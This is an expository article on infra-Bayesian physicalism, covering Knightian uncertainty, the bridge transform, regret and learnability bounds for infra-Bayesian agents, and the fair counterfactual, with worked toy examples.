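# Learnability and regret for infra-Bayesian physicalist agents, and how Cartesian agents are recovered as a special case

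## Background: two ways to describe an agent and its world

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of agents that reason about a universe that includes them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it on 30 November 2021, in an article with two companion pieces containing proofs, and Kosoy has since renamed it formal computational realism. The theory draws on decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and on learning theory, which studies how well an agent can learn to perform in a world it doesn't initially know. Its agents have no fixed boundary between themselves and their surroundings. They have beliefs about which computations the universe runs, and they locate themselves by finding their own program among those computations.

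Most existing theorems about learning concern Cartesian agents, whose mathematical definition includes a boundary between the agent and its environment. A theory without this boundary therefore needs its own definition of what it means for an agent to learn. Ideally, it would also include Cartesian agents as a special case, so that the existing theorems could be kept.

In the older model, an agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations back, and a hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation after any sequence of actions and observations. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Physical theories do not take this form. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan that quantum field theory describes fields and has no term for what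 an eye will see when the head turns by two degrees. To use the theory, a Cartesian agent also needs "bridge rules" that translate the fundamental quantities of physics into its observations, and its actions back into those quantities. These rules are far messier than the laws themselves, and the extra complexity makes the true hypothesis slower to learn.

A physicalist agent leaves the physical theory as it is, written from a bird's-eye view, and looks for itself in that theory. The agent knows its own source code, a program that takes a history (the actions and observations so far) and returns the next action. Kosoy's example is a room that may be red. If, under a hypothesis, the universe runs the agent's program on the input "red room", the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent needs no separate rule to connect the room's atoms to its camera. But it does need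 a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program, and that definition requires a kind of uncertainty that ordinary probability does not provide.

### Sets of beliefs and worst-case loss

A contribution on a finite set X of possible outcomes gives each outcome a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the contribution is a probability distribution. An ultracontribution is a non-empty set of contributions that is closed (it contains its limit points), convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and downward closed (if it contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution that gives no outcome a larger weight). If at least one member is a probability distribution, the set is an ultradistribution.

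The expected loss of a single contribution θ is the usual sum, θ(L) = Σ θ(x)L(x), where L(x) is the loss the agent suffers if x happens. The expected loss of an ultracontribution Θ is the largest value that any member gives:

Θ(L) = max over θ in Θ of θ(L).

An agent with such beliefs chooses whatever makes this worst case as small as possible.

Suppose the agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Its ultracontribution contains every distribution in that range and everything below them, that is, all pairs of weights (a for heads, b for tails) with a ≤ 0.4, b ≤ 0.8 and a + b ≤ 1. If the agent loses 1 on heads and nothing on tails, its worst-case expected loss is 0.4. If it loses 1 on tails and nothing on heads, the worst case is 0.8. Under a single probability these two losses would sum to 1, but here they sum to 1.2 because a different member of the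 set is the worst one in each case. An agent that used the midpoint, 0.3, would rather risk a loss of 1 on heads than accept a certain loss of 0.35, while the worst-case agent would accept the certain loss.

An agent that has no single probability for an event faces what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The simplest way to model it is with a closed convex set of full probability distributions. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series, calls these credal sets and gives the same minimax rule for them. The downward closure adds nothing to the expected loss if losses are never negative. It matters when the agent rules something out. If the agent also supposes that the coin does not show tails, it keeps only the contributions with no weight on tails, and these put at most 0.4 on heads. The agent does not scale the weights back up to 1, so the set still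 shows that heads never had a probability above 0.4.

Kosoy told Filan that the agent should not simply average over its set, because averaging brings back a well-known weakness of Bayesian learning. Imagine an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a regular pattern, which one of the agent's hypotheses describes correctly. The agent knows nothing about the odd days, so it treats those bits as fair coin tosses, when in fact two-thirds of them are zeros. This error about the odd days can keep the agent from learning the right pattern for the even ones. If its hypothesis instead allows any behaviour on the odd days, the true sequence lies inside the set, and the agent does at least as well as it would in the set's worst case. An agent inside the universe it is trying to describe normally faces this problem, since it cannot hold a complete model of something larger than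 itself.

### Computations and physics in one hypothesis

The theory applies this kind of uncertainty to mathematics as well as to physics. An agent with limited computing power may not know whether a very long number is prime, even though the answer is fixed. To represent this, Kosoy and Appel take a finite set R of programs and a finite set Σ of possible outputs. A computational universe assigns an output from Σ to every program in R, and Γ is the set of all computational universes. For example, if R contains two programs and Σ contains the outputs 0 and 1, the computational universes are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of these matches the programs' actual outputs.

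Every computational universe assigns an output even to programs that never halt. Kosoy told Filan that this is harmless. No observation could bear on the fictitious output, so the agent stays uncertain about it. It matters, however, that R includes the agent's own program, with a separate entry for each history the agent might receive as input.

The physical side is described by a finite set Φ of physical states. A "state" can be a whole history of the universe across space and time. The set may differ between hypotheses, so that one describes atoms and another describes tables and chairs. A physicalist hypothesis is a pair (Φ, Θ), where Θ is an ultradistribution on Γ×Φ. Θ represents a joint belief about what programs output and what the physical world is like. The important information is in how the two depend on each other. For example, someone who has started a long calculation on a computer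 knows neither its result nor which number will appear on the screen, but is quite sure that the two will match.

The definitions and numbered propositions below are Kosoy and Appel's, while the lamp in this toy example is invented and the calculations with it are deduced from their definitions. There is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, so Γ = {0, 1}. The lamp is either dark or lit, so Φ = {dark, lit}. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, which means that it allows any weighting of 0 and 1. It does know the distribution over dark and lit given each output, which is φ(0) for output 0 and φ(1) for output 1.

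The agent uses such a hypothesis to infer which computations the universe runs. The theory represents the answer as a set α of computational universes that the physical world does not distinguish. Kosoy and Appel call the content of α "physically manifest facts". In the earlier example with two programs and four computational universes, α = {00, 01} means that the physical world depends on the first program's output, which is 0, but not on the second's. If α contains all four universes, the world depends on neither output. If α = {01}, it depends on both. There are also intermediate cases, such as α = {00, 11}, where the world depends on whether the two outputs agree but not on their shared value.

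A computation is realised when all members of α agree on its output. A smaller α therefore means that the universe runs more.

The set α must contain the true computational universe, since the physical world cannot exclude the outputs that programs really have. The set elΓ consists of all pairs (y, α) where α is a set of computational universes and y belongs to α. The lamp's single program gives four such pairs. The program is realised in (0, {0}) and (1, {1}), but not in (0, {0, 1}) or (1, {0, 1}). A physicalist agent's loss is a function on elΓ. Since elΓ does not involve Φ, the agent can apply the same loss to a hypothesis about atoms and to one about tables and chairs.

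Because of this set-up, α records whether a computation runs but not how many times. Kosoy defended this to Filan with examples. Two servers in separate rooms that run the same program look like two copies of it, and perhaps they still do when they stand side by side. A single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against random errors is much harder to classify, and there is no obvious point at which two copies become one. The same program run on two different inputs, however, does count as two computations. The argument has some force, but a function on elΓ cannot express the view that ten exactly identical lives of suffering are worse than one.

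### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes the joint belief Θ about computations and physics and adds α to it. The result, Br(Θ), is an ultracontribution on Γ×2^Γ×Φ, where 2^Γ is the set of all subsets of Γ. Kosoy explained the main idea to Filan as comparing how the physical world would look under the different possible outputs of a program. If it would look the same, there is no reason to say that the universe runs the program. If the possible worlds under different outputs have nothing in common, the universe certainly runs it. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap gives a probability that the universe runs it.

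The standard measure for this is the total variation distance, t = ½ Σ |φ(0)(x) − φ(1)(x)|, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Proposition 2.6 of the 2021 article covers exactly the one-program case. Under Br(Θ), the largest probability that the program is unrealised equals 1 − t. Three versions of the lamp give these values:

| Chance that the lamp is lit if the output is 0 | Chance that it is lit if the output is 1 | t | Largest probability that the program is unrealised |
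|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first version the lamp ignores the program, and in the last it displays the output. The middle version mixes the two. With probability 0.3 the lamp ignores the program and lights with probability 1/3, and with probability 0.7 it displays the output. The lamp therefore lights with probability 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 when the output is 0, and 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 when the output is 1. Any pair of distributions can be split this way into a shared part of size 1 − t and a part of size t that reveals the output, and t is the smallest possible size for the revealing part (Proposition 2.5).

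For any number of programs, the article's Definition 1.1 reads as follows. A contribution θ on Γ×2^Γ×Φ belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if

1. supp θ ⊆ elΓ×Φ, and
2. for every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s×id)₊θ ∈ Θ.

The first condition, introduced above, is that θ puts weight only on combinations in which the true computational universe belongs to α. (The support, supp, is the set of points with positive weight.) The second condition is easiest to read from right to left. First, (s×id)₊ replaces each computational universe y with s(y) and leaves α and the physical state unchanged. Then χ removes the weight from any point where s(y) is outside α. Finally, pr drops α, leaving a contribution on Γ×Φ. The original hypothesis Θ must already allow this contribution for every s.

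θ may treat a group of computational universes as physically indistinguishable only if swapping one for another within the group, with the physical world held fixed, never leads to something the agent's own hypothesis forbids. Weights that add up to less than 1 also become unavoidable at the deletion step.

The value 0.3 in the table follows from these conditions. Let u(lit) be the total weight that θ puts on a lit lamp together with α = {0, 1}, and u(dark) the same for a dark lamp. The s that turns both outputs into 0 keeps all of this weight, because 0 is in α, and moves it to output 0, where the hypothesis allows at most 0.1 for lit and 0.9 for dark. Similarly, the s that turns both outputs into 1 gives limits of 0.8 and 0.2. So u(lit) is at most 0.1 and u(dark) at most 0.2, and their sum is at most 0.3. One contribution that reaches this limit has output 0 throughout, puts 0.1 on a lit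 lamp and 0.2 on a dark one, both with α = {0, 1}, and puts the remaining 0.7 on a dark lamp with α = {0}.

The transform bounds the probability from one side only. Even when t is 0, Br(Θ) contains contributions in which the universe does run the program, because a smaller α always passes the substitution test if a larger one does. Kosoy and Appel accept this deliberately, because a lamp that doesn't depend on the program is no evidence that nothing else does. A more detailed description of the same world might include a machine in the next room that runs it. As a result, the original transform can never rule out that a program runs. A later variant, the conservative bridge transform of Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), removes this restriction.

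When the agent has several hypotheses, Kosoy and Appel transform each one separately, drop its physical states, and only then take the average, because averaging first can change the result. Suppose the agent gives probability ½ to a lamp that lights exactly when the output is 1, and ½ to a lamp that lights exactly when the output is 0. Under either hypothesis, t is 1 and the universe certainly runs the program. But if the agent averages the two hypotheses first, the average allows a lamp that is lit half the time whether the output is 0 or 1. The lamp's state then gives no information about the output, and the program may be unrealised with probability 1.

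### Why a single distribution will not do

Not all of this could be done with ordinary probabilities, even though they are a special case, because with a single distribution almost every program counts as running. The simplest example is an agent that is certain of an arithmetic fact, such as 2 + 2 = 4. It can never put a computational universe with a different answer into α, because substituting that universe would produce something its belief rules out. The sum therefore counts as realised in every world the agent considers, including worlds where nothing ever computes it.

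Ordinary uncertainty hardly helps. Suppose the agent gives the lamp's program even odds of returning 0 or 1, and the lamp lights one time in three in both cases. Intuitively, this lamp has nothing to do with the program. The agent's distribution puts 1/6 on "output 0, lit" and 1/6 on "output 1, lit". Now suppose some θ in the bridge transform has weights that add up to 1 and puts some weight on output 0, a lit lamp and α = {0, 1}. A substitution that turns 0 into 1 and leaves 1 alone moves that weight to "output 1, lit", on top of the 1/6 already there, so the total exceeds the hypothesis's limit of 1/6. The same argument works for any single distribution and any number of programs, so under every contribution of full weight, the universe runs every program. Contributions of smaller weight can avoid this, which is the reason for "more or less". Here the agent can put ½ on the program being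 unrealised, but only by discarding the other ½.

Knightian uncertainty avoids the problem because it does not assign a fixed weight to each output. When the hypothesis allows every weighting of the outputs 0 and 1, moving weight from one to the other gives another allowed weighting, so only the lamp's behaviour can rule out the move.

The same holds for the agent's beliefs about itself. The programs in R include the agent's own program applied to each possible history. An agent that assigned a definite probability to each of its future actions would have to conclude, more or less, that the universe runs its program on every history, including those that never take place. The agent needs Knightian uncertainty about its own actions to pick out the histories it might live through.

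## Regret and learnability for a Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses take its policy (the rule that picks an action after each history) as an input, so the agent does not need beliefs about its own actions. This also makes its performance easy to define in terms of regret, which is the policy's loss under a given hypothesis minus the loss of the best policy for that hypothesis.

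Suppose first that the hypothesis is of the older, purely probabilistic kind, called an environment and written μ. A policy π and an environment μ together determine a probability distribution μ^π over destinies, where a destiny is a complete sequence of actions and observations. Each turn t brings a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1. Over an endless life the total would usually be infinite, so the theory discounts later turns by a factor γ slightly below 1 and uses the weighted average

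L_γ = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t ℓ_t.

An agent with this loss cares mainly about its next 1/(1 − γ) turns or so, which means that a γ closer to 1 stands for a longer life. The regret of π in μ is

Reg(π, μ) = E_{μ^π}[L_γ] − min over π′ of E_{μ^π′}[L_γ].

A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to 0 in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. The policies cannot depend on the environment, which the agent has to discover. When γ is close enough to 1, the time spent discovering it hardly affects the discounted average.

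David Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, collects the standard examples. Bandits, which are environments where the observation depends only on the current action, are always learnable. With a row of slot machines, for example, the agent only needs to play the best machine so far and try the others less and less often. Classes of environments with finitely many hidden states are also learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

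That proviso excludes traps, and the simplest trap needs only two environments. In the first, an agent that starts with action a has loss 0 on every turn forever, while one that starts with b has loss 1 on every turn forever. In the second, the losses are swapped. If a policy starts with a with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These sum to 1, so at least one is ½ or more, however long the agent lives, because the first action determines every later loss. No policy has low regret in both environments, so the class is not learnable.

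Matolcsi remarks that neither the classical nor the infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps, although the real world is full of them (death, for example). Both theories mostly avoid this problem by being restricted to learnable classes.

### From environments to laws

The hypotheses of an infra-Bayesian agent are laws. A law Λ maps each policy π to a closed convex set Λ(π) of probability distributions over destinies. One way to make a law is to start from a set of environments and let Λ(π) contain μ^π for every μ in the set, together with all mixtures and limits of these distributions. A law of this kind is causal, since each environment in the set reacts only to what the agent has actually done. Newcomb's problem does not fit this pattern. There a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice, and what the world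 can do depends on the policy itself. (A wider class, the pseudocausal laws, matters for the translation into physicalism.)

The expected loss is again the worst case over the set, and the benchmark is the smallest such loss that any policy can achieve:

V(Λ) = min over π′ of max over θ in Λ(π′) of θ(L_γ),

Reg(π, Λ) = max over θ in Λ(π) of θ(L_γ) − V(Λ).

The definition of learnability stays the same, with laws in place of environments.

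This benchmark can be much less demanding than the classical one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change on every turn for any reason. If a turn without a payout counts as a loss of 1, the worst-case loss is 0.7 on the first machine and 0.6 on the second, so V(Λ) = 0.6 and an agent that always plays the second machine has no regret. The agent still has no regret if the first machine in fact pays out 70% of the time and the second only 40%, even though playing the first machine would have halved its loss.

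The trap carries over as well, since a single environment is a law whose sets have one member each. It disappears if the agent puts both environments into one causal law, but only because the benchmark changes. The worst-case loss of a policy is then the larger of p and 1 − p. A coin toss achieves ½ and no policy does better, so the coin toss has no regret, even though the agent's prospects are as bad as before. Any class that consists of a single law is learnable, because regret measures only the loss from not knowing which hypothesis holds, not the loss from whatever the hypothesis itself leaves open.

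### Why Bayes-optimal policies learn

An agent with several laws can have an ordinary probability distribution over them as its prior. The prior is non-dogmatic if it gives every law Λ_i in a countable class a positive weight w_i. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it minimises the weighted sum of its expected losses under the laws. The theorem is that if the class is learnable, policies that are Bayes-optimal for a non-dogmatic prior learn it.

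The proof takes three steps:

1. Some family of policies learns the class, by assumption. Its weighted average regret, Σ w_i Reg(π, Λ_i), also tends to 0. To see this, choose finitely many laws that carry almost all of the prior weight. For γ close enough to 1, the regret under each of them is small, and the remaining laws contribute little because regret never exceeds 1.
2. The weighted average regret differs from the weighted average loss only by Σ w_i V(Λ_i), which doesn't depend on the policy. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore has the smallest average regret of all, and its average regret tends to 0 too.
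3. Regret is never negative, so no single term can exceed the whole sum. Hence Reg(π, Λ_i) is at most the average regret divided by w_i, and it tends to 0 for every i.

Matolcsi gives this proof for environments and notes that it works unchanged for laws. The only fact it uses about a hypothesis is that regret lies between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees little about the speed of learning, since the third step allows for a law with a prior weight of one in a thousand to have a thousand times the average regret. Bayes-optimal policies are also usually intractable to compute, so most researchers look for any policy with low regret.

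### When the truth is in no hypothesis

Suppose that no hypothesis describes the true environment μ completely, but that μ obeys some law Λ in the class, so that μ^π lies in Λ(π) for every policy. It follows at once from the definition of regret that

E_{μ^π}[L_γ] ≤ V(Λ) + Reg(π, Λ).

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as Λ guarantees. If μ obeys several laws, the inequality holds for each, and the law with the lowest V(Λ) gives the best guarantee. A classical regret bound covers only the environments in the class, so it gives no guarantee here.

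Matolcsi shows how badly a classical learner can behave when the true environment is outside its hypothesis class. Suppose action a has no loss, action b has a loss of 1 per turn, and neither affects the observations, so the agent should always play a. Its hypotheses are all bandits. Consider the policy that plays b as long as the observations alternate strictly between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to a after the first exception. Under any bandit, the alternation is unlikely to last more than a few turns, so the policy has very low regret on every hypothesis in the class. But if the observations really do alternate, it plays b forever. Adding finite-state environments to the class handles the alternating sequence, but another policy can fail in the same way on a different regular sequence, such as one that marks the square-free numbers (those that no square larger than 1 divides).

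Laws help in this case, as an example with invented numbers shows. Observation 0 adds a loss of 3 and observation 1 adds none, on top of the action's loss. The world shows 0 on square-free turns and 1 on all others. About 61% of whole numbers are square-free, so an agent that always plays a loses 1.82 per turn, and one that always plays b loses 2.82. If the only law that covers this world is "anything may happen", the benchmark is a loss of 3 per turn, and the agent that always plays b stays within it. Adding the law "every turn divisible by 4 or 9 shows 1, and the rest is open" leaves two-thirds of the turns open and lowers the benchmark to 2. This world satisfies the new law, so a policy that responds to the square-free sequence with b, losing 2.82 per turn, has a regret of at least 0.82. A learner of this class therefore can't keep such a policy, even if it doesn't know that turns divisible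 by 25 or 49 also show 1.

By the same arithmetic, a persistent mistake is in general incompatible with learning only if the loss it causes plus what the agent would lose anyway exceeds the benchmark of some law that the world satisfies.

Bayes-optimal policies are harder to mislead, but Matolcsi gives an example in which one is misled. The observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of good observations if the agent plays b until some later turn. The promise is false, and a new message follows with an apology and another promise. If the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses in which such messages are true, and very little to any other explanation of Morse code, the agent plays b for a sizeable fraction of its life. The prior is contrived, but a prior over laws can have the same defect. Conversely, a good enough classical prior can avoid some of the problems that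 motivated laws. As Matolcsi recounts, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff's prior, which favours sequences with short programs, learns a fixed value on the even bits whatever the odd bits are, but they left the noisy version open.

### The hot stove

Overall, Matolcsi considers the guarantees weak, and his best-known illustration is a hot stove. An agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand. It is raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, which fits its assumption that everything it can't predict will go as badly as possible. Then the rain stops, which might still be a trick to get it to touch the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more than an unburnt hand, so the regret bound allows the agent to touch the stove, because it would still do better than the minimum its law guarantees.

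One possible repair is to add laws that limit how bad the unexplained part of the world can be on average. Matolcsi doubts that this works, because an average has to be taken over some time frame. A world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate any law with a fixed time frame. A law about the average over the agent's whole life would have to depend on γ, and then learnability fails. For example, an agent could never test the hypothesis that a stove burns people for half of their lives and then turns things to gold without losing too much.

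In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, Kosoy replied that the agent would touch the stove to explore, which every learner has to do even if it looks foolish, as chemists probably once did. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already finished exploring and had burned its hand many times, so it was odd that it should lose the guarantee because the weather changed. Kosoy then agreed that the regret bound doesn't rule out this behaviour, but argued that natural algorithms wouldn't show it. They pick a hypothesis that is plausible given the evidence and follow a sensible policy for it, so they would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

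Kosoy also looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude the behaviour, and first suggested that an agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true law. But an environment can obey two laws at once, one more specific than the other, and there may be no policy optimal for both. Kosoy withdrew the idea and tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, since it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

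Matolcsi seems to be right that low regret alone does not keep the agent away from the stove, and Kosoy conceded this mathematical point. Neither of them proved whether the algorithms that people would actually use stay away from it.

### How fast an agent can learn

Learnability requires only that average regret goes to zero, however slowly. Work since 2024 gives rates of convergence, mainly for bandits whose arms (the available actions) have unknown sets of outcome distributions. This work uses rewards instead of losses and adds up regret over T rounds, so the benchmark is T times the best worst-case reward per round. Total regret of order √T corresponds to average regret of order 1/√T. Õ hides logarithmic factors.

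With finitely many arms, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits achieve Õ(√T) regret. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) extends this rate to infinitely many arms. One of its examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. People in one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is fixed but unknown, while the split between the two destinations can change daily for any reason, including the lights themselves. The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and optimistically picks the one with the highest worst-case reward, where the worst case covers everything the hypothesis leaves open. It then plays the best arm under that hypothesis until the results allow it to narrow the set.

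The main term of the bound is Õ(R S⁻¹ D_Z² D_W^{5/6} √T). D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of linear conditions that each hypothesis imposes, and R measures how unevenly the description of the class is scaled. S measures the angle at which the plane of permitted average outcomes cuts the set of all possible outcomes. If the plane is almost tangent to that set, a small error in estimating the plane can cause a large error in estimating the worst outcome, and the bound becomes too large to be useful.

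The bound also requires the reward to be convex and not too steep as a function of the outcome, and each hypothesis to constrain the average outcome by linear equations. This last assumption is restrictive because many natural laws are inequalities ("at least 40% of the time"). Kosoy gives a family of problems whose limiting case is a set of inequalities in D dimensions, and there every algorithm has regret of order at least T^{(D−3)/(D−1)}, which is T^{0.8} for D = 11.

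*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) treats a much more general problem. Each hypothesis assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to every decision, and nature may choose from the set in any way, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient measures how much regret an agent must still risk when the outcomes of its decisions barely distinguish the remaining hypotheses from its current estimate. The parameter ε sets how small a difference counts as "barely". If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can estimate outcomes well enough, total regret grows no faster than some power of T below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves this. The upper and lower bounds on regret still differ. When the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the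 upper bound is about T^{3/4} and the lower bound is about T^{1/2}.

For the bandits with linear constraints, this method improves the dependence on the dimension from D_Z² to D_Z. It also covers episodic problems with a changing state. With n states, k actions and episodes of H steps, the regret over T episodes is Õ(H√(n³kT)), while the best earlier bound grew like T^{2/3}. The new bound assumes a limit on the total reward that an episode can guarantee. There are no traps, because every episode starts afresh and mistakes can't affect later ones. For a single run without resets, Matolcsi reports a theorem of Kosoy's that finite-state laws are learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the environment does, but gives no rate.

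None of these algorithms comes with a guarantee about computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives one for the special case where the arms and the outcomes both form Euclidean balls, the reward is linear, and the constraints are linear equations whose planes are bounded away from tangency. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time and has regret Õ(√T), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm plays one arm for a block of rounds and moves on when the average outcome differs too much from what it has seen before, which happens only about log T times. Each block adds at most about λ to the regret, where λ is a parameter of the algorithm, and each round adds a further 1/λ, so the total is roughly λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T balances the two terms.

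Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, which is probably the most ordinary case. Most of the hard cases are hard because of planning, which means finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is already known. But Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy and learning is still hard.

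### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for small problems without a changing state. Its belief is a finite set of pairs, each consisting of a weighted probability distribution and a number called the offset. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds to the offset the value it would have had in those histories. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. The agent chooses by the usual worst-case rule. The worst case always occurs at a corner of the set, so the program stores only the corners.

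With a single pair, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one in four test bandits. Given two slot machines with interval probabilities, it always played the second, as it should. The Bayesian agents in this comparison had worse worst-case results, but each was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have played the second machine. In a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 1 and 10, the agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the optimal policy. It knew the prizes and the accuracy in advance, so this test did not require learning.

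The most informative experiment has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1000. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about it. These are the results for agents that always take the action they currently rate highest:

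| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian agent with the right prior and does far better than one with the wrong prior. The tradeoff is high regret in safe worlds, where its median regret is 39.6. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret. The median would then mean that the agent chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

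Aryal and colleagues say that their agent's regret grows linearly with time, but they measure it against a policy that knows the true world. The agent has almost no regret when measured against the best worst-case policy for a law that contains both the safe and the risky version, because that policy is to pull the worse arm and collect 0.3 per turn. To discover that the world is safe, the agent would need the two versions as separate hypotheses and many more than 100 pulls. It could then learn which one holds, because the "trap" arm is not a trap in the strict sense. A catastrophe here causes a large loss but does not affect later turns.

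## How a physicalist agent scores a policy

To work out how it would fare under a policy π, a Cartesian agent only has to look up Λ(π). A physicalist hypothesis doesn't take the policy as an input, because the agent's own behaviour is part of what it describes. Kosoy and Appel therefore need a rule that turns "suppose I follow policy π" into an operation on the agent's beliefs. The definitions in this section are theirs, and the calculations in the toy examples are deduced from those definitions.

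### Supposing a policy

Let G be the agent's program, and let G_y(h) be the action it returns on history h in the computational universe y. The bridge transform gives the agent an ultracontribution on elΓ, the set of pairs (y, α). The agent supposes that it follows a policy π by choosing a set of pairs compatible with π. The policy's score is the worst-case expected loss over the contributions that put all their weight on this set.

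As with the coin that was supposed not to show tails, the agent does not scale the remaining weights back up to 1. This gives it a second reason to be completely uncertain about its own actions. Suppose its hypothesis were a single distribution that gave probability 0.9 to going left and 0.1 to going right. The contributions that put all their weight on "right" would weigh at most 0.1, so if losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss of going right would be at most 0.1, however bad the outcome. The agent would therefore tend to favor the actions it considered least likely. If it has Knightian uncertainty about its actions instead, every policy keeps contributions of full weight, and the agent can compare their losses.

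What remains is to say which pairs are compatible with π. The obvious answer, Definition 1.4 of the 2021 article, is the naive counterfactual:

C_naive(π) = all (y, α) in elΓ such that G_y(h) = π(h) for every history h.

This follows updateless decision theory, in which an agent decides in advance what its program will do on every possible input. The condition does not depend on the set α, so it covers every run of the agent's program, including runs that begin with a forged memory.

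### Why the naive version blocks learning

Kosoy described the problem to Filan as waking up with certain memories and not knowing whether the remembered events happened or someone is simulating an agent that already has those memories. An agent in this position can't safely draw conclusions from what it remembers.

A small example shows how this prevents learning. An agent must wait two turns, while a light flashes once per turn, and then go left or right. Its loss is 0 if the universe runs some program P and 1 otherwise. If the agent does anything but wait during the flashes, P never runs. There are two possible worlds, and both keep a lasting trace of everything the agent's program does.

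In the first world both flashes are red, and P runs if the agent then goes left. In the second world both flashes are green, and the agent's choice afterwards doesn't affect whether P runs. But a machine there also runs the agent's program directly on the memory "I waited, saw red, waited, saw red", and P runs only if that copy goes right.

The agent ought to find this easy, since the first flash already tells it which world it is in. Under the naive counterfactual it is hopeless:

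| Policy after two red flashes | Loss in the first world | Loss in the second world, naive | Loss in the second world, fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For each world, some policy achieves a loss of 0, but no policy does so in both. Every policy therefore has a regret of 1 in one world or the other, as in the trap of the previous section. A longer series of flashes wouldn't help, because the machine could forge a longer memory. The last column is for the version that Kosoy and Appel adopt instead.

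### The fair version

The fair counterfactual (Definition 1.5) makes the agent answerable only for histories it has really lived through. For each pair (y, α), let H(y, α) be the set of histories h that meet two conditions:

1. Wherever h records an action a after an earlier history g, every y′ in α has G_{y′}(g) = a.
2. At least one destiny that continues h is consistent with y.

Then

C_fair(π) = all (y, α) in elΓ such that G_y(h) = π(h) for every h in H(y, α).

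The first condition uses α to check that the universe ran the program on every earlier history g and that each output matches the action recorded in h. This rules out memories with gaps and memories of actions the agent wouldn't have taken. Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would count as a gap. Kosoy answered that it would not, because the continuity is logical rather than physical, so an agent that resumes where it stopped has an unbroken history.

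The second condition concerns the agent's computer. Kosoy and Appel assume a relation that specifies which destinies are consistent with which computational universes, but they don't specify how the agent operates the machine. If the agent tells its computer to run a program r and then observes the answer i, the destiny is consistent only with computational universes in which r outputs i. Suppose a faulty machine reports that 91 is prime. In a computational universe where the primality test returns "no", nothing that follows this report belongs to H(y, α), so the agent isn't responsible for what its program does after the report. Without this condition, the agent couldn't learn any mathematics from its computer, for the same reason that it couldn't trust its memory.

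In the example, the machine runs the program on the full forged memory but never on its first half, "I waited and saw red". Nothing in the second world depends on what the program would do after that first half, so the members of α differ on it and the first condition fails. The fair counterfactual then leaves the copy's answer open under every policy. In the worst case, the copy goes left and the loss is 1 whatever the agent does, so no policy has regret in the second world. Going left after two red flashes now has no regret in either world.

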